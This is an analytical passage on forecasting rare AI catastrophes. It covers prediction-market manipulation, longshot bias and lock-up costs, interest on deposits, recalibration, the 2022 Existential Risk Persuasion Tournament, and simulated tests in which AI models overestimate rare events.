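Someone may trade to change the forecast rather than to make money. Early evidence suggested that other traders would soon undo the effect of such trades. Camerer placed and then cancelled random bets at racetracks, and their effect seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where users trade with a play currency that they could at the time convert into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought "no" until it fell by five, and they left the third alone. No trade cost more than 200 units of the currency, worth about $2.

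The $2 trades created a gap of ten points between the average prices of the "yes" and "no" groups. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. A follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars found the same pattern over six days. Its trades shifted prices by four points and cost $15.72 on average. Prices there seemed to recover faster, but the sample was too small to be sure.

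In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, prices don't fully recover for two reasons. Other traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they limit how much they bet against the new price. Some also treat the price as evidence and change their minds. A question on Event A seems especially vulnerable to the second effect, because most people have no firm view on whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about prices that low. Manifold's dealer uses a different formula from the log rule, and the $2 limit reduced the number of markets priced near 0% or 100%. A five-point increase would also multiply a 0.1% forecast by 51.

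But the log rule makes low forecasts cheap to manipulate. With *b* at $1,000, moving a price from 50% to 55% costs $105, while moving it from 0.1% to 1% costs $9.05, so a campaigner could make a disaster look ten times as likely for under $10. If a regulator had committed to halting a model's release when the forecast passed 0.5%, about $4 would be enough to trigger the halt from 0.1%. Pushing the price down ties up more money but can end up even cheaper. An AI company that wanted to lower the forecast from 1% to 0.1% would deposit $2,303 and, unless the disaster happened, get it all back with a $9.05 profit.

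Raising *b* increases the cost of manipulation and other traders' expected profit from reversing it in the same proportion. With *b* at $1 million, raising the price from 0.1% to 1% would cost $9,050, and a trader who knew that 0.1% was right would expect to earn $6,740 by moving it back. The sponsor would need a reserve of $6.9 million for this one question.

A cheaper precaution is to publish an independent forecast next to the market price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's data, prices had reversed 47% of the shift after a week in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, compared with 23% in the others. The difference is only weakly significant, and questions that appear on both sites may differ in other ways. But it fits the model, in which traders with another source of probabilities learn less from a manipulated price.

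## Longshot bias in market prices and how to correct for it

Prices of unlikely outcomes tend to be too high even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Griffith described this longshot bias at American racetracks in 1949, and Ali later found it in more than 20,000 horse races. The two main explanations are that bettors overestimate small chances, or that they judge the chances correctly but accept a poor average return because they like the prospect of a big win. Snowberg and Wolfers, in *Explaining the Favorite–Longshot Bias* (2010), tested both explanations using bets on combinations of horses and found that misjudged probabilities fitted better. However, racetracks run pari-mutuel pools, where simultaneous late bets can produce the same bias. Contract markets are a better test because buyers know the price they are paying.

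### What buyers of cheap contracts have lost

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied 588 million trades that 2.48 million accounts made on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. They compared the price of every purchase in a settled market with the contract's payout at settlement, ignoring fees and any earlier resale. The result depends on whether they give equal weight to dollars, to contracts, or to groups of related contracts that Polymarket lists together, such as one for each candidate in an election.

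| What counts equally | Return on purchases below 10 cents | 95% interval | Return on purchases at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.28% |
| Each group of related contracts | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.39% |

The loss per dollar is the largest because buyers spent most of their money in groups with poor returns. Without the ten largest groups, the loss per dollar falls from 19.35% to 10.6%. Groups with many contracts also did worse than average, which lowers the figure in the second row. A sponsor who wants to list one contract on Event A can't tell which row applies. Standalone contracts lost 2.3% on average, contracts in groups of two to five gained 39.5%, and contracts in groups of 26 or more lost 34.2%.

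The losses are large only relative to the low prices. Buyers of these longshots paid 1.17 cents per contract on average, and about 0.94% of the contracts paid off. Reading the average price as a probability would therefore have overstated the chance of a payout by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

The bias also varies by subject.

| Category | Return on purchases below 10 cents, each contract equal | Each dollar equal |
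|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9% |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% |

Only politics and crypto show losses that are clearly different from zero in both columns. Sports, which accounts for more than half of the contracts, shows no longshot bias, although the interval around its second figure runs from −75% to +111%.

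Losses on Kalshi were much larger. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected prices for 46,282 contracts from Kalshi's opening in 2021 to April 2025, using the last trade and prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. Some of that loss may be due to Kalshi's contracts trading in whole cents. Anyone who bought a contract worth a tenth of a cent had to pay at least ten times its value, and many contracts are nearly worthless in the last days of a market.

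Kalshi's records also identify who posted each offer and who accepted it. Across all prices, traders who accepted offers lost 31.5% on the average contract, and those who posted them lost 9.6%. Both groups lost heavily on the cheapest contracts. A separate study by Becker splits Kalshi's gains and losses by role and by whether the trader bought "yes" or "no". The side matters because many people seem to prefer "yes". Edelstein (2026), in *Study's Finding*, reports work by Robert Bartlett and Maureen O'Hara on 41.6 million Kalshi trades. In markets on whether a named person or company will do something, traders bought "yes" about 61% of the time, and "yes" won about 32% of the time. Demand for "yes" was therefore lopsided, but that alone doesn't establish overpricing, since a "yes" that wins 32% of the time is fairly priced at 32 cents.

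In weather markets, the bias depends on the time left. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, followed 2,189 daily contests over the maximum temperature in ten cities. Contracts below 10 cents were too expensive by about 0.9 percentage points two days before the peak, but slightly too cheap three to nine hours before it. The larger error was in contracts between 75 and 95 cents, which were too expensive by about ten points six hours before the peak, the reverse of the usual pattern.

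### How little of this resembles Event A

A contract on Event A would have about nine years to run, and its fair price could be a tenth of a cent. The studies cover very different contracts.

| Study | Time left when people traded | Cheapest prices |
|---|---|---|
| Bürgi and colleagues, Kalshi | At most ten days | 1 cent |
| Qiu and Qiu, weather | At most 48 hours | Under 10 cents, as one group |
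| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, Polymarket | Any, within a sample of three years and four months | Above zero, with an average of 1.17 cents |

The Polymarket sample must include many purchases under 1 cent, because the average price is so close to 1 cent. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't report a separate result for cheap contracts with years left, and their breakdown by closing date stops at 30 days. Per dollar, buyers lost 10.9% on longshots due to close within a day, 15.1% on those due within a week, and 29.9% on those due within a month. The losses grow with the time left, but nobody can confidently extend a trend from 30 days to nine years.

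Page and Clemen (2013) examined longer horizons, using over 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. Prices were fairly accurate close to settlement. With more than 100 days left, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points toward 50%, though even 20 cents is far above a price of 0.1%.

### Four explanations

*Misjudged probabilities.* People asked directly for a small probability often overstate it, so traders may do the same. Bürgi and colleagues built a model of Kalshi in which traders disagree and choose whether to post offers or accept them. The model fitted the data only if it assumed that the average trader's belief lay between 6% and 12% of the way from the true probability to 50%. Without that assumption, the model predicted that traders who post offers would profit most on the cheapest contracts, but they actually lost most on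 them. At the middle setting of 9%, the average trader would estimate a 4.6% chance for an event whose true chance is 0.1%. Nobody has tested that prediction, because the model was fitted to prices grouped into ten-cent bands.

On Polymarket, by contrast, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the largest errors in the middle of the price range. Contracts at 35 to 40 cents paid off 5.9 percentage points less often than their price implied, and contracts at 60 to 65 cents paid off 7.3 points more often. Below 10 cents, the error never exceeded about half a point, and it changed sign from one cent to the next. Theories that attribute the bias to misjudgement instead predict the strongest distortion at the extremes, and they don't explain why the bias vanishes in sports.

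If a group of gamblers with a taste for long odds sustained the bias, the same accounts should keep buying longshots and should take most of the losses. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe confirmed only the first part. They ranked accounts by how much they had favoured longshots over the previous six months. The top tenth supplied 26.6% of the next month's spending on longshots, and 30% of them were still in the top tenth six months later. But they lost 22.0% per dollar, only slightly more than the 20.3% everyone else lost. This counts against the idea that a small group of reckless buyers sustains the bias, though not against a mild liking for long odds among traders in general.

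*Differing beliefs.* A few people who think an outcome is likely can keep its price up if sceptics don't bet enough against them, as five worried people did in the Event A pool example. This would explain why buyers at every level of experience lose money on longshots. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided accounts into five groups by past activity, the two least experienced groups lost 38% and 44% per dollar, and the most experienced lost 22%. But they couldn't test this explanation directly, since trading records don't show what traders believed. Better-informed sellers would also produce similar losses.

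A trader who thinks a longshot is overpriced has to pay trading costs to bet against it. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach) found much wider gaps between buying and selling prices for unlikely outcomes on Polymarket than for others. Fees do not appear to be the main cause of longshot buyers' losses, because these buyers also lost money in markets without fees (20.8% per dollar, with an interval that includes zero). Accepting the seller's price does not fully explain the losses either, because buyers who posted their own offers lost 17.6%.

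The remaining cost comes from the money a seller has to tie up. Polymarket reduces it for some groups of contracts by letting a single deposit back several at once. If tied-up money mattered, buyers of longshots in those groups should lose less. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that they lost more, 25.8% per dollar against 9.8% elsewhere. This is weak evidence because the two sets of contracts concern different subjects, and it mostly covers short waits. At an interest rate of 4%, tying up a dollar for three weeks costs 0.23 cents, about the size of the average gap between price and payoff on longshots. A cost that small is hard to detect among the other differences between markets, but over nine years it is larger than every other effect in this section.

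### How lock-up lets a wrong price survive

Let *P* be the price of "yes", *p* the true probability, *T* the number of years until settlement and *r* the yearly return that traders can get elsewhere. A trader who bets against the event pays 1 − *P* for a "no" contract and receives $1 with probability 1 − *p*. The same money invested elsewhere would grow to (1 − *P*)(1 + *r*)^*T*. If the exchange pays nothing on deposits, buying "no" is the better investment only when

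1 − *p* > (1 − *P*)(1 + *r*)^*T*

which rearranges to

*P* > 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*

Below that level, an overpriced "yes" can stay overpriced because traders seeking a profit have no reason to sell it. The table gives the level for a return of 4%.

| Time to settlement | True chance 0.1% | True chance 1% | True chance 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.43% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| One year | 3.9% | 4.8% | 8.7% |
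| Nine years | 29.8% | 30.4% | 33.3% |
| Ten years | 32.5% | 33.1% | 35.8% |

A contract on Event A that paid no interest could therefore trade at 29% without attracting sellers who believed the probability was 0.1%, or even 1%. Buyers also lose interest, but on a much smaller stake, and someone who believes the probability is 0.1% would buy "yes" only below 0.07%. Between those two prices, a profit-seeking trader with that belief does nothing. The effect is the same as a 30% takeout in a pari-mutuel pool.

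For Event B, the level is 29.7% regardless of what a seller believes about extinction, because a "no" contract pays in every future where the seller is alive to collect.

These levels are upper limits, and a price gets near them only if somebody is willing to buy there. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a case where this happened, a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months "no" traded at around 96 cents, which implies a 4% chance of his return if read as a probability. A trader who put $1,000 into "no" would have earned about 4.2% for waiting most of a year, roughly what a savings account paid. The formula's ceiling for a one-year contract on an impossible event is 3.8%.

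Lock-up also makes prices drift. If "no" trades at a price that leaves sellers indifferent, that price must rise by 4% a year to keep them indifferent. "Yes" on an event with a constant 0.1% chance would fall from 29.8% nine years out to 3.9% with one year left and 0.1% at the end. Anyone reading those prices as probabilities would think the danger was receding, even though no trader had changed their mind.

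Gebele and Matthes tried to measure the effect across Polymarket. They took markets in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week, and used the highest prices at each distance from settlement to estimate the price of a nearly certain dollar. Before any adjustment, these contracts paid off more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every 100 days left until settlement. Correcting for the estimated discount for waiting removed between 48% and 88% of that growth, depending on which of three definitions of "highest" they used. The three definitions imply average yearly returns of 3.1%, 4.4% and 6.9%.

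The sample leaves out markets whose price later reversed sharply. That is reasonable for isolating the cost of waiting, but it removes some of the cases in which the unlikely outcome happened, which are the important ones for someone interested in disasters. The estimate therefore probably overstates how much of the gap came from waiting.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) found a much smaller effect in a simulation. Ten trading agents run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 traded contracts on an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Each agent saw 200 random draws as evidence and could also invest in a safe asset or a risky one. Moving settlement from four days to two years away raised the average price error by only 0.72 percentage points. The formula above would have let a 5% event trade at up to 12%, and the theoretical model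 that Maresca adapted predicted an error of about six percentage points.

The agents aimed only to end with more money, so few of them had any reason to buy an overpriced "yes". Real markets also contain people who buy for fun, to hedge or to make a point, and a contract on an AI disaster would probably attract all three. Lock-up stops other traders from correcting the overpricing but doesn't create it.

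### Interest on positions

The best correction is made before anyone trades, by removing the cost of waiting for a contract to resolve. The two largest platforms have started to do this. Maresca reports that Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, with rates of 3.25% and 4% respectively as of February 2026. Kalshi can change its rate. Polymarket pays only on long-dated markets that it selects, so a sponsor would have to check that a contract on Event A qualified.

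If the platform pays a yearly rate *i* on the current value of a position, the ceiling becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r* − *i*)^*T*

When *i* equals *r*, the ceiling is *p* and the distortion disappears, but a small shortfall in interest brings much of it back. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere and gets 3.25% would let a 0.1% event trade at up to 6.6% over nine years. To keep the ceiling under 1%, the interest must be within 0.10 percentage points of what the trader could earn elsewhere. Some traders compare the interest with the return on shares rather than on savings. One who expects 10% a year from shares, and doesn't mind the risk, would not bet against the same event at any price below 41%, even with 4% interest.

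Doubts about the platform have the same effect. If traders think there is a 1% chance each year that the exchange fails and they lose their deposits, the ceiling is about 8.7% even with full interest. A sponsor can reduce this effect by having an independent custodian hold the stakes in government bonds and pass on all the interest. This costs the sponsor little because the interest comes from the deposits.

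The evidence that paying interest helps is encouraging but indirect. In Maresca's simulation, interest removed about 83% of the effect of the long wait on accuracy. Agents put 62% of their wealth into the market, up from 17% without interest, compared with 75% when the event settled in four days. In real trading, Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain contracts stayed closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as expected if interest helps. But the two platforms also differ in their users, fees and subjects. When Polymarket introduced interest, the returns that Gebele and Matthes estimated did not obviously change, partly because trading had by then moved to shorter contracts.

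They also point out that paying interest on only some markets could lead traders to demand a higher return from every contract that doesn't pay it. A trader can buy both "yes" and "no" in a market that pays 4% and earn the interest with no exposure to the outcome, which raises the return available on the platform.

Full interest compensates sellers for waiting but doesn't reward them for being right. Suppose Event A trades at 1% and the true chance is 0.1%. A trader who puts $99,000 into "no" expects to gain $900 over nine years on top of the interest, about 0.1% a year, and loses everything if the disaster happens. Bürgi and colleagues give similar reasons why competition hasn't eliminated the bias on Kalshi. Traders who post offers and buy contracts at 50 cents or more earn 2.6% on average, but with a standard deviation of 33%, and most markets are too small to interest professionals, with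 about $9,000 staked on the median contract. A sponsor who wants an accurate price for Event A will probably have to pay a dealer's subsidy as well as interest.

### Sharing one deposit among several contracts

When a sponsor lists several outcomes of which exactly one must happen, sellers don't need a full deposit for each. In a race between three candidates, someone who holds "no" on two of them will receive at least one dollar. Polymarket lets that person exchange the two contracts for a dollar now and a "yes" on the third candidate, so only the value of the "yes" is tied up until settlement.

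Gebele and Matthes calculate that if a trader can exchange *m* "no" contracts in this way, the shortfall caused by waiting is shared among them, so each falls short of a dollar by only 1/*m* of the usual amount. Consistent with this, they find that nearly certain contracts in such groups trade closer to a dollar than similar contracts elsewhere, and that those in the larger groups come closest. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found larger longshot losses in the same kind of group, but this does not necessarily conflict with the finding on prices. They measured the average return on all cheap purchases, most of them made with little time left, while Gebele and Matthes looked at the highest prices at a given time before settlement.

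A sponsor could use this for Event A by listing seven outcomes: no AI disaster before 2036, and six rising bands of deaths. Someone who thinks all six bands are too expensive can buy "no" on each, get five dollars back immediately, and keep a "yes" on "no disaster". The price of that "yes" stays locked up for nine years. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest, the six disaster bands can therefore add up to nearly 30%, an average of about 5% each. Without the shared deposit, each band could reach 30%.

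Sharing deposits therefore reduces the error on each band but leaves the total chance of disaster as distorted as before. It is worth doing in addition to paying interest on deposits, because it lets a seller cover a whole ladder of bands with one deposit. It does not help with a single yes-or-no contract.

### Recalibrating from past prices

Recalibration replaces a contract's price with the frequency at which similar contracts paid off in the past. If contracts priced at 1 cent have paid off 0.6% of the time, a price of 1 cent becomes a forecast of 0.6%. Weather forecasters and pollsters correct their numbers in similar ways. The method takes little work, but it needs enough settled contracts that resemble the new one.

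The corrected price for Event A depends on which contracts are treated as similar. If the returns per dollar in each Polymarket category apply at every price under 10 cents, a price of 1% becomes 0.54% if Event A counts as politics, 0.81% as tech, 0.28% as finance and 1.25% as weather. Of these four corrections, only the one for weather raises the price, and it would lower the price if each contract counted equally instead of each dollar.

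The choice of correction formula also matters, because one that fits the general pattern can give impossible results at the lowest prices. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the profits on "yes" contracts at each price, to test for bias rather than to correct for it. The line fits well overall across thousands of contracts, but it implies a winning chance of −0.7% for a contract at 1 cent and a negative chance at every price below about 1.7 cents.

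Qiu and Qiu worked with the logarithm of the odds to avoid impossible values. They fitted a flexible curve to weather markets from December to May and applied it to 310 contests in July. The average log score, where lower is better, improved from 1.4450 to 1.4445, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also tested betting against the longshots that had looked too expensive in the earlier months. The 11,924 bets won 97.8% of the time but lost 0.13% before fees. The bias measured in one season had disappeared two months later, even though these markets settle every day and the cities and rules stayed the same.

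A more principled approach is to correct for lock-up directly, by dividing the "no" price by the estimated value of a delayed dollar, as Gebele and Matthes did. This works tolerably for contracts that settle within a year. But suppose a nine-year contract on Event A pays no interest and "yes" trades at 30%. The corrected probability is 0.37% if traders want a 4% annual return, 1.2% if they want 3.9%, and negative if they want 4.1%. Nobody knows traders' required return to within a tenth of a percentage point, and the three estimates on Polymarket ranged from 3.1% to 6.9%. The contract itself therefore has to pay interest, because no later calculation can recover a probability below 1% from a price that includes 30 points of compensation for waiting.

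Suppose, though, that the sponsor pays full interest and the price settles at 0.1%. Checking whether such prices are right requires a record of past contracts at that level. Estimating the true frequency to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence, takes about eight events that happened. At a rate of one in a thousand, that means about 8,000 independent settled questions. Polymarket's tech category had 1,016 groups of related contracts in more than three years. If every group had included a contract priced at exactly 0.1 cents, about one would have been expected to pay off if the prices were right. Zero or two payoffs would also have been unremarkable, but correcting the price to match them would have meant cutting it to zero or doubling it.

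Prices that low are also limited by the platform's minimum price increment. Kalshi's was one cent in the period Bürgi and colleagues studied. Polymarket's smallest is a tenth of a cent, so a contract worth 0.03% of its payout can't trade below 0.1%.

More data would enlarge the sample of low-priced contracts but would not make those contracts resemble one on Event A. Thousands of contracts on what a celebrity will do by Friday can show how traders treat a 0.1-cent contract that settles on Friday. They provide no information about a contract that settles in 2036, pays out in a damaged economy, and has buyers who want the public to worry. A sponsor who publishes a market price for Event A should therefore publish the raw price with the interest paid on deposits and the ceiling it implies. Readers can then see that a price of 3% under a ceiling of 6.6% is compatible with a true chance of 0.1%.

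## Asking forecasters directly and combining their small probabilities

A sponsor can avoid lock-up, takeouts and the search for sellers by asking people for their probabilities. A poll also shows what each person thinks, while a market gives a single price that leans towards whoever bet the most. On ordinary questions, polls have done well against markets. In the IARPA tournaments, the superforecasting programme of Tetlock and colleagues asked volunteers for probabilities on more than 400 questions. Its squared errors were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, rival teams, and a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But the tournaments avoided rare events, and Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested whether their way of selecting and training forecasters helps with tail risks.

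### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the first public forecasts of AI extinction risk for which superforecasters had a financial incentive. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who also forecast nuclear, biological and climate risks. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts as they argued in teams, and each team summarized its arguments in writing. The Forecasting Research Institute paid for accuracy and gave prizes for written reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. On questions about years after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting what others would say.

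According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Hadshar reports that both groups would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk.

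The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The gap is proportionally wider for 2050, when AI, nuclear war and natural disasters add up to 0.04% and the total is 0.3%. The tournament had no figure for pathogens by 2050, but the superforecasters' figure for 2100 was only 0.012%, so pathogens can't explain the gap. Medians need not add up exactly, and some people may have had other causes in mind. Even so, a sponsor who asked for the 2050 total would have got a number about seven times as high as one who added up the parts.

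The medians also depend on who took part and who stayed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating catastrophic risks may not think like the rest of their field.

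### The scale changes the answer

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US according to a post Williams wrote with the institute. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then asked people from the same sample the same questions in a different format. It showed them ten examples of probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are lower than in the first format by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

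The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which change moved the answers. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments that help separate the two. A risk ladder lists familiar hazards in order of probability, so that people can compare them with the risk they are estimating. People gave very different estimates on different scales, such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000", and seeing a ladder or a few comparison risks did not shrink the difference. The comparison risks did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but had less effect on estimates of more likely events. In the institute's survey, both the format and the examples probably lowered the answers.

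Asking people about a small probability can change how much weight they give it. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris 2023, written with the institute) describes a "Heisenberg effect" in which people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but overweight them when a question draws attention to them. A poll on Event A therefore can't measure the probability people would have acted on if nobody had asked.

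An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected superforecasters and AI experts to be less sensitive to the format than the public, because most experts already had views on the topic and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If changing the format moved experts' estimates by three orders of magnitude instead of six, their 3% probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 would become 0.003%.

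A sponsor can easily check the effect of the answer format by giving half of a panel the percentage version and the other half the "1 in X" version. If the medians for Event A are 1% and 0.05%, the format alone has changed the estimate by a factor of twenty, and the sponsor should publish both. A commenter on Morris's post suggested asking in steps, starting with the order of magnitude and then narrowing it down. This makes people consider small numbers, but the sponsor has to choose the range of options, which may itself suggest an answer.

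The sponsor could also fix the probability and ask for the quantity, as a spread contract does, by asking what death toll has only a 1% chance of being exceeded. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats in seven surveys, in which 1,147 people answered some of the same questions both ways. A sponsor could copy this design to see which format gives steadier answers about Event A. As with a spread contract, a small change in the probability can move the death toll a long way.

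### What the first 38 settled questions show

The scale effect shows that at least one set of answers is badly wrong, but only outcomes can show which. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The outcomes of the AI questions surprised both groups, the superforecasters more.

| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
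| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to one if they were independent, but all four depend on how fast language models improved. If they amount to one surprise, the ratio is closer to three to one.

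Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. In climate technology, the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the total was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Their higher estimates of AI risk could also prove either more or less accurate than the superforecasters' estimates.

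The other comparisons reflect the questions more than the forecasters' skill. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who gave each of those events a probability of zero would have appeared very accurate, and would appear just as accurate on Event A until it happened.

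Similar accuracy on short-run questions gives a sponsor no reason to discard either group's view of long-run risk. It doesn't show that the two views are equally likely to be right, because the short-run questions hardly tested them. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of these questions but disagreed strongly about the risks the questions were meant to predict. The outcomes of the questions they agreed on can't show which group is right about those risks.

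Even better forecasts of AI progress would settle only part of the dispute. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank only from a factor of nine to a factor of six. (The follow-up also used a looser definition of extinction than the tournament, which may account for some of the change.)

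One of the tournament's questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

### How many questions would test a 1% forecast

The same lopsidedness affects any test of forecasts about rare events. Suppose a panel says that each of *n* independent events has probability *r*, and none of them happens. If the panel is right, the chance of that result is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject a claim if the result would have had less than a 5% chance were the claim true, so rejecting the panel's forecast would take about 3/*r* events, none of which happened.

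| Panel's forecast for each event | Questions without an event needed to reject it as too high |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Even if all 38 of the tournament's settled questions had been about rare events, and none of those events had happened, forecasts of 7% for each would still have passed the test.

Forecasts that are too low can be rejected sooner. Suppose a panel gives 0.1% to each of 300 events whose true chance is 1%. Two or more events would be enough to reject the panel's forecasts, and there is an 80% chance of that happening. But this test requires the 300 events to be unrelated, which real disasters rarely are. The probabilities of 300 AI incidents in the same decade would mostly rise and fall together, as they did for the four AI outcomes in the tournament.

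Tetlock and colleagues describe the sceptics' argument that it might take centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated in the tails, and that even then people would have seen only one run of history. They also point to measures of skill that cope better with sparse data, but these can't make up for the lack of observed events.

### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

Simulated worlds can be rerun many times, and Morris's 2023 post proposed using them to test how accurately top forecasters judge tiny probabilities. The institute listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its coming work in 2025. The closest published result appears to be *ForecastBench-Sim*, in which Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 AI models to forecast events in two games and an epidemic model.

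AI models are worth testing because they now answer many ordinary forecasting questions about as well as skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, concludes this for real short-run questions, though the best systems' results overlap too much with the superforecasters' to show that the systems are better. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the parity in *Not So Fast*, saying that AI models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, though its sample is small. Neither side's evidence covers rare catastrophes.

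For rare events, Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, the open-source version of the 1989 city-building game SimCity, and let it run without a player. They paused 15 of the game's cities after 20 and again after 30 game years, and each time gave the models a written report of the city's state and history, including past disasters. They then asked 25 yes-or-no questions about each of four periods ending 3 to 10 game years later, 3,000 questions in all. They also restarted each city from each pause 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happened is its true probability, apart from sampling error.

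The tail questions were the 940 whose event happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of replays. Another test of the same kind used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete.

| | Micropolis | FreeCiv |
|---|---|---|
| Tail questions | 940 | 300 |
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Range of the 24 models' average forecasts | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
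| Models that beat a constant forecast of 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Models that beat the frequency in other simulated worlds | 16 | 9 |

Every model overestimated the rare events, by factors of about 3 to 20 in Micropolis. Models that scored higher on the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability overestimated less there (a rank correlation of −0.68). In FreeCiv, the models that did best on rare events were the ones that gave low probabilities to everything, and they did worse on more likely events.

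Some of this overshooting would happen even to a forecaster with perfect judgment. Suppose two questions look identical in the report, but one event has a true chance of 1% and the other 19%. A forecaster who says 10% for both is calibrated, but only the 1% event qualifies as a tail question, so the forecast looks ten times too high. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the replays start from the full state of the simulation, while the models are given only a summary of it. In FreeCiv the models' average forecasts were too high for rare events and too low for more likely ones, as a poorly informed forecaster's would be. But the models also failed to use information they had, since the frequencies from other games tracked the true probabilities much better than the models' forecasts did.

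Lee and colleagues chose tail questions according to their probability across all the replays. Choosing them by what happened in a single run would have been worse, because a test that scores only the cases in which a disaster struck gives the best score to whoever exaggerated the most.

The instructions may also have made the models careless about small probabilities. In the Micropolis prompt, Lee and colleagues told the models that their answers would be judged by the Brier score, but scored the tail questions with a version of the log score. On a $100 scale, answering 5% when the truth is 1.5% costs 12 cents under the Brier score and $1.76 under the log score. Both rules reward honesty, and Lee and colleagues have not tested whether the models' answers depend on which rule is named in the prompt. They also ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting that each allowed, and say that the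 size of the overshoot depends on details of how they asked.

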